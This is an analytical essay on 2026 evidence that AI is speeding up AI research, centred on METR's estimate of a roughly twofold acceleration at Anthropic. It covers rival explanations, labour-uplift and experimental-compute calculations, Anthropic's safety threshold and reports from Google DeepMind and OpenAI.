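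Time horizons grew faster in 2026 than most of these forecasters expected. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By November 2026, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best models had horizons of roughly one working week. Without any slowdown, the long-run trend in the compute-slowdown paper implied a one-week horizon around 2028. That paper's model could explain the faster growth only if research and training compute were growing about twice as fast as before.

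The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, at about $20 billion against $18 billion, but that research uplift, meaning AI's usefulness to researchers, was behind it. The main reason is that the scenario's starting estimate of uplift was too high, because METR had not yet published its trial of open-source developers. By late 2025, the AI Futures Project thought uplift had only reached the level it had originally assumed for early 2025.

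In August 2026, the project estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's early-2026 section on coding automation was largely accurate, but its prediction that China would consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026 was not.

Kwa's inputs imply a labour uplift of about 1.9 in mid-2026, or 2.6 if AI could already do half of research tasks in January. His later, disputed estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic is near the top of this range, but Anthropic may be ahead of other companies.

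The survey's answers may also now be too low. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both groups in a separate panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. METR has since estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, which is less than threefold and covers only one company. The last two-year period that could satisfy the survey question begins in January 2027.

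## What observed acceleration at AI companies implies

Forecasters usually use what AI systems can do to estimate how fast research will go. If a company's models have started to improve faster, the same equations can be solved in reverse for the labour uplift that could have caused it. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, supplies a starting number, but outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind it.

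### METR's measurement

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had benchmark scores for the unreleased models and the date each became available to most employees, but they did not try the models themselves.

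The main public result concerns AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

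Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This judgement also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders have to infer how much research labour contributed to that progress and how much the progress improved capability. Seeing the evidence might not settle much, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions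 matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that explanation hard to maintain. Anthropic had already estimated the speed-up in its system cards, at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a smaller Haiku model. These estimates use much of the same data as METR's, so they add little independent support.

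The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt had expected overall progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. That range fits his earlier guess about Mythos Preview, since under his formula a serial labour acceleration of 1.55 gives an overall speed-up of about 1.18.

### What else could have caused it

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It calls this estimate subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

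METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Before the assessment, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Mythos Preview, had suggested that the model might belong to a new, larger tier that used more compute than the trend would predict. If so, later models could return to a slower pace. METR's answer carries more weight because it had the internal compute figures. The same analysis also suggested that Anthropic might optimise its models for its internal benchmarks, which is harder to rule out. METR notes that those benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

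*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, responds to METR's report with a more serious rival explanation. Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same change in training method that sped up OpenAI a year earlier. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the public ECI roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's rate did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and the break is visible without any internal data.

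This would also help explain the figure of 1.4. If OpenAI had already sped up during METR's baseline period, including its models would raise the baseline and shrink the apparent acceleration.

METR's account is partly compatible with this. METR thinks that much of the initial speed-up in late 2025 had causes other than AI, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The public data cannot confirm the second claim. The faster pace has lasted a year, but OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 also lasted, without useful agents to sustain it. A second break at OpenAI would be better evidence for AI labour, because OpenAI adopted large-scale reasoning training long ago and its staff now use agents heavily.

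### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The cause of the speed-up matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if a plausible cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

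In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company was less confident in this conclusion than before, because its most concrete tests of research tasks had begun to saturate.

The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the acceleration might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe,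 but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

That reading is reasonable, but less secure than the headline figure makes it look. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI mattered, while METR compared it with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate could be too high. If Anthropic had sustained a rate 20 percent faster in some earlier period, the measured 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But AI coding tools may already have been helping during METR's baseline period, in which case the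 true acceleration is larger.

### From doubled progress to labour uplift

Cotra uses METR's result to work out how much AI must be helping researchers. Since training compute did not speed up, algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. If P is the multiple by which capability progress has risen and s is the share of earlier growth that came from algorithms,

research speed-up = 1 + (P − 1)/s

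When P is 2, the research speed-up is 3 if algorithms supplied half of earlier growth and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra's main estimate is therefore 2.5 to 3, which Cotra then widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

To infer the increase in labour from the speed-up in algorithmic progress, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experimental compute have equal weight. Progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of the research speed-up.

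Other assumptions from earlier in the chain give different answers. In each row of the table, experimental compute stays on its previous path:

| Assumption | Labour uplift for a research speed-up of 2 | Labour uplift for a research speed-up of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Cotra: equal weights, no duplicated work | 4 | 9 |
| Equal weights, with λ = 0.75 for duplicated work | 6.3 | 19 |
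| Equal weights, σ = 0.7 | 5.4 | 26 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.5 | unlimited | impossible |

The bottom row shows that the observation could count against strong complementarity. If σ were 0.5, no amount of AI labour could have tripled the rate of algorithmic progress without more experimental compute. A threefold speed-up at a company that had kept experimental compute on its old path would therefore show that σ is above 0.5. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether this happened there.

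### The cost of keeping up a faster pace

Cotra's range is for the uplift a company needs when progress first speeds up. Holding the new pace takes more and more labour, because ideas get harder to find. Cotra assumes that the human workforce and the supply of compute grow no faster than before, so AI has to provide the extra labour. She estimates that holding the pace requires an uplift of about 10, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

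The Jones equation can reproduce that figure. Let x be the research speed-up, g the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and t the number of years since progress sped up. With λ and β both equal to 1 and equal weights on labour and compute,

labour uplift = [x · e^((x−1)·g·t)]²

The exponential term is the extra algorithmic efficiency that the company has gained, which makes each further proportional improvement harder by the same factor. If efficiency used to triple every year, g is 1.10, and the required uplift grows as follows:

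| Research speed-up | At the start | After five months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| 2.5 | 6.3 | 25 | 169 |
| 3 | 9 | 56 | 729 |

Cotra's uplift figure of 10 matches a research speed-up of 2 that has lasted about five months. A speed-up of 3 that has lasted a year, as a simple reading of METR's result would suggest, would require an uplift of 729, and nobody at Anthropic reports anything close to that.

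Returns to research may be better than the table assumes. If β were 0.5, which makes r equal to 2, a threefold speed-up lasting a year would require an uplift of 81, and a twofold speed-up would require 12. Something besides AI labour may also have supplied part of the gain. A new training method could have opened up a new set of easy improvements, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies, or experimental compute could have grown faster than before.

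Staff reports give at most weak support for Cotra's uplift of 10. In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji reactions said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure is also a serial labour acceleration, which is much harder to achieve than the same speedup on one's own tasks, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

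Survey corrections reduced Anthropic's earlier fourfold figure to 1.2 to 1.8. The same corrections would reduce 12 to about 4 to 5. On Cotra's assumptions, that would be enough to start a doubling of capability progress but not to sustain it for long. The closeness of 10 and 12 therefore only weakly supports either number.

### Who gets credit for the experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that growth in experimental compute did not speed up. Tadepalli objected on November 28 that this is unlikely. When AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute.

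Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI multiplies effective labour by K and the company multiplies its experimental compute by K as well. The research speed-up is then

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a log scale, labour contributes 55 percent of the speed-up and compute 45 percent. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that figure includes the effect of the extra experiments, AI's direct share is 0.55 × 80, or 44 percent. Experimental compute then accounts for 36 percent, and other causes for the remaining 20 percent.

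Scaling compute in step with labour follows from the rule that a company should keep adding chips until the last one is worth no more to research than it costs. In this function, the value of an extra chip depends on the ratio of effective labour to compute. If AI triples effective labour, that value returns to its old level only once compute has tripled too.

The rule holds only if the research budget can triple and the price of chips does not rise. With a fixed budget, the company would buy no extra chips, because under Cobb-Douglas the best division of spending between staff and chips never changes. AI would then keep the whole 80 percent.

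Anthropic's research budget is certainly not fixed, but its chips may well get more expensive at the margin. To run more experiments, it must either obtain more chips in a tight market or take them away from final training runs and paying customers. If the marginal cost of compute is proportional to the amount used, raised to the power θ, AI's direct share of the total becomes

0.8 × (0.55 + θ)/(1 + θ)

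| Rise in marginal cost with each doubling of experimental compute | AI's direct share | Experimental compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44% | 36% |
| 15% | 50% | 30% |
| 41% | 56% | 24% |
| 100% | 62% | 18% |

Tadepalli's main claim, that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, fails if marginal cost rises by more than about 15 percent with each doubling. The broader point holds up better because experimental compute still accounts for nearly a fifth of the acceleration even if marginal cost doubles each time.

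Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives some of his replies to such objections. For compute to account for only 20 percent of the acceleration, with nothing left over for hiring or other causes, its marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling. If the explanation was instead that Anthropic reallocated its chips too slowly, the company would have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because Anthropic presumably reviews its use of compute all the time.

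AI's direct share also depends on the weights. Ho and Whitfill's estimate gives labour only a third of the weight, which would lower the share to 27 percent if compute rose in step. Interviews with staff also suggest that compute mattered. According to Barlark, one researcher told METR that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were. METR did not expect experimental compute to become a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, though. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can simply allocate more of it.

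Extra experimental compute would also make METR's finding easier to reconcile with other evidence on labour uplift. The next table assumes equal weights and that algorithms supplied half of earlier growth. It attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, together with any extra experiments that AI made worthwhile, and leaves out the rising cost of holding the pace:

| Capability progress compared with the earlier rate | Labour uplift if experimental compute kept to its old path | Labour uplift if it rose in step |
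|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 2.8 | 15 | 3.9 |

With METR's main estimate of 1.9, the uplift is 6.0 in one case and 2.4 in the other. Trials and surveys suggested an uplift of 1.5 to 2.5 for Anthropic in the spring of 2026. An uplift of 2.4 in the autumn fits that range easily, while 6.0 would require a very fast rise over the summer. This favours Tadepalli's account, although the spring range is rough and Anthropic introduced stronger models between spring and autumn.

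### Should compute growth caused by AI count?

Barlark reports that Tadepalli considers a charitable reading of METR's 80 percent, in which METR credited AI with the extra experiments because they were worth running only once AI had arrived. Whether that is right depends on the purpose of the number. Suppose K is 3:

| Labour uplift from AI | Experimental compute | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
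| none | unchanged | 1 |
| 3 | unchanged | 1.83 |
| none | tripled | 1.64 |
| 3 | tripled | 3 |

If Anthropic would not have run the extra experiments without AI, removing AI takes the company from the last row to the first, so AI caused the whole speed-up. If Anthropic would have tripled its experimental compute anyway, removing AI takes it only to the third row, so AI caused only part of the speed-up. An estimate of AI's effect on the company so far should include the compute growth that AI caused, which requires finding out how much of the growth that was.

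The second row is often the relevant one for a forecast, because it gives the speed-up when a company has no more chips to assign to experiments. A rise in research speed that depends on a growing stock of chips is therefore not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. A company can also move chips to experiments from serving customers or from final training runs, but only until it has no more to move.

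Tadepalli argues that if experimental compute explains much of the acceleration, rules that restrict it would slow progress more than METR's attribution suggests. Anthropic's threshold is ambiguous because it contrasts automated research with acceleration in compute but does not cover compute that grew because of automation.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing a history of its experimental compute. It has begun to share figures on how it allocates compute, but it describes them as a snapshot, so they cannot show whether experimental compute grew in step with labour uplift.

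### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Reports from other companies are more mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

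AI may still have helped Google's researchers. If labour uplift were 2, the labour exponent 0.5 and algorithms half of capability growth, research would be 1.41 times as fast and overall progress 1.21 times as fast. An increase of that size is hard to detect in a noisy index, given that METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. AI may also have helped keep the rate steady, because maintaining a constant pace takes growing research effort.

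A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in a November 29 interview that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Conditions may have changed within those weeks, but the two statements could also both be true without any change, because AI can be a major factor in gains that arrive at the usual rate. An executive's remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than an index the company has tracked over time, so the October report should count for more until Google publishes a newer measurement.

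OpenAI's figures measure inputs and activity. Coding inference's share of research compute rose 100-fold, so it must have started at 1 percent or less, and the share may still be small. The increase shows that AI labour is growing quickly, but not how much that labour adds. Chips that run coding agents are also unavailable for experiments.

The 1.6-fold growth in experiments per researcher that Naam cited bears more directly on Tadepalli's assumption. If experiments kept pace with labour uplift, uplift was about 1.6, which is close to the lower estimates for Anthropic. If uplift was much higher, OpenAI did not increase its experiments to match, perhaps because it lacked the chips. Both conclusions are tentative because a count of experiments does not capture changes in their size.

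### Whether the pace will keep rising

METR found a faster rate, but one year of AECI scores with a single break cannot show whether the rate itself is still increasing.

Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, because better AI speeds up researchers more, and writes that a naive extrapolation would then imply superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz cites a similar projection by Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal data on automation. In that projection, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

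The staff reports allow a rough check on whether progress is compounding. Reported uplift rose from 4 in the spring to 12 in October, which raises research effort by a factor of 1.7 if the labour exponent is 0.5. Anthropic's models gain about 1.5 AECI points a month, if thezvi is right to equate a 1.5-point lead with a month of progress, so they gained about nine points over that period. Research effort therefore grew by about 6 percent per point. Self-sustaining acceleration requires roughly 15 percent when r is 1, so even these generous self-reports imply growth that is too slow unless r is above 2. But the two polls asked different groups different questions, and a six-month average could hide faster recent growth.

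The next gains may also differ in kind. METR reports that AI working alone could not yet add a great deal to the parts of training that matter most, but that researchers saw early hints that this could change soon. So far, AI at Anthropic has mostly made human researchers faster, and the value of that help is limited by how many good ideas people have and how many experiments they can run. AI that chose research directions well by itself would relax the first limit, and a calibration based on 2026 data would then underestimate the effect.
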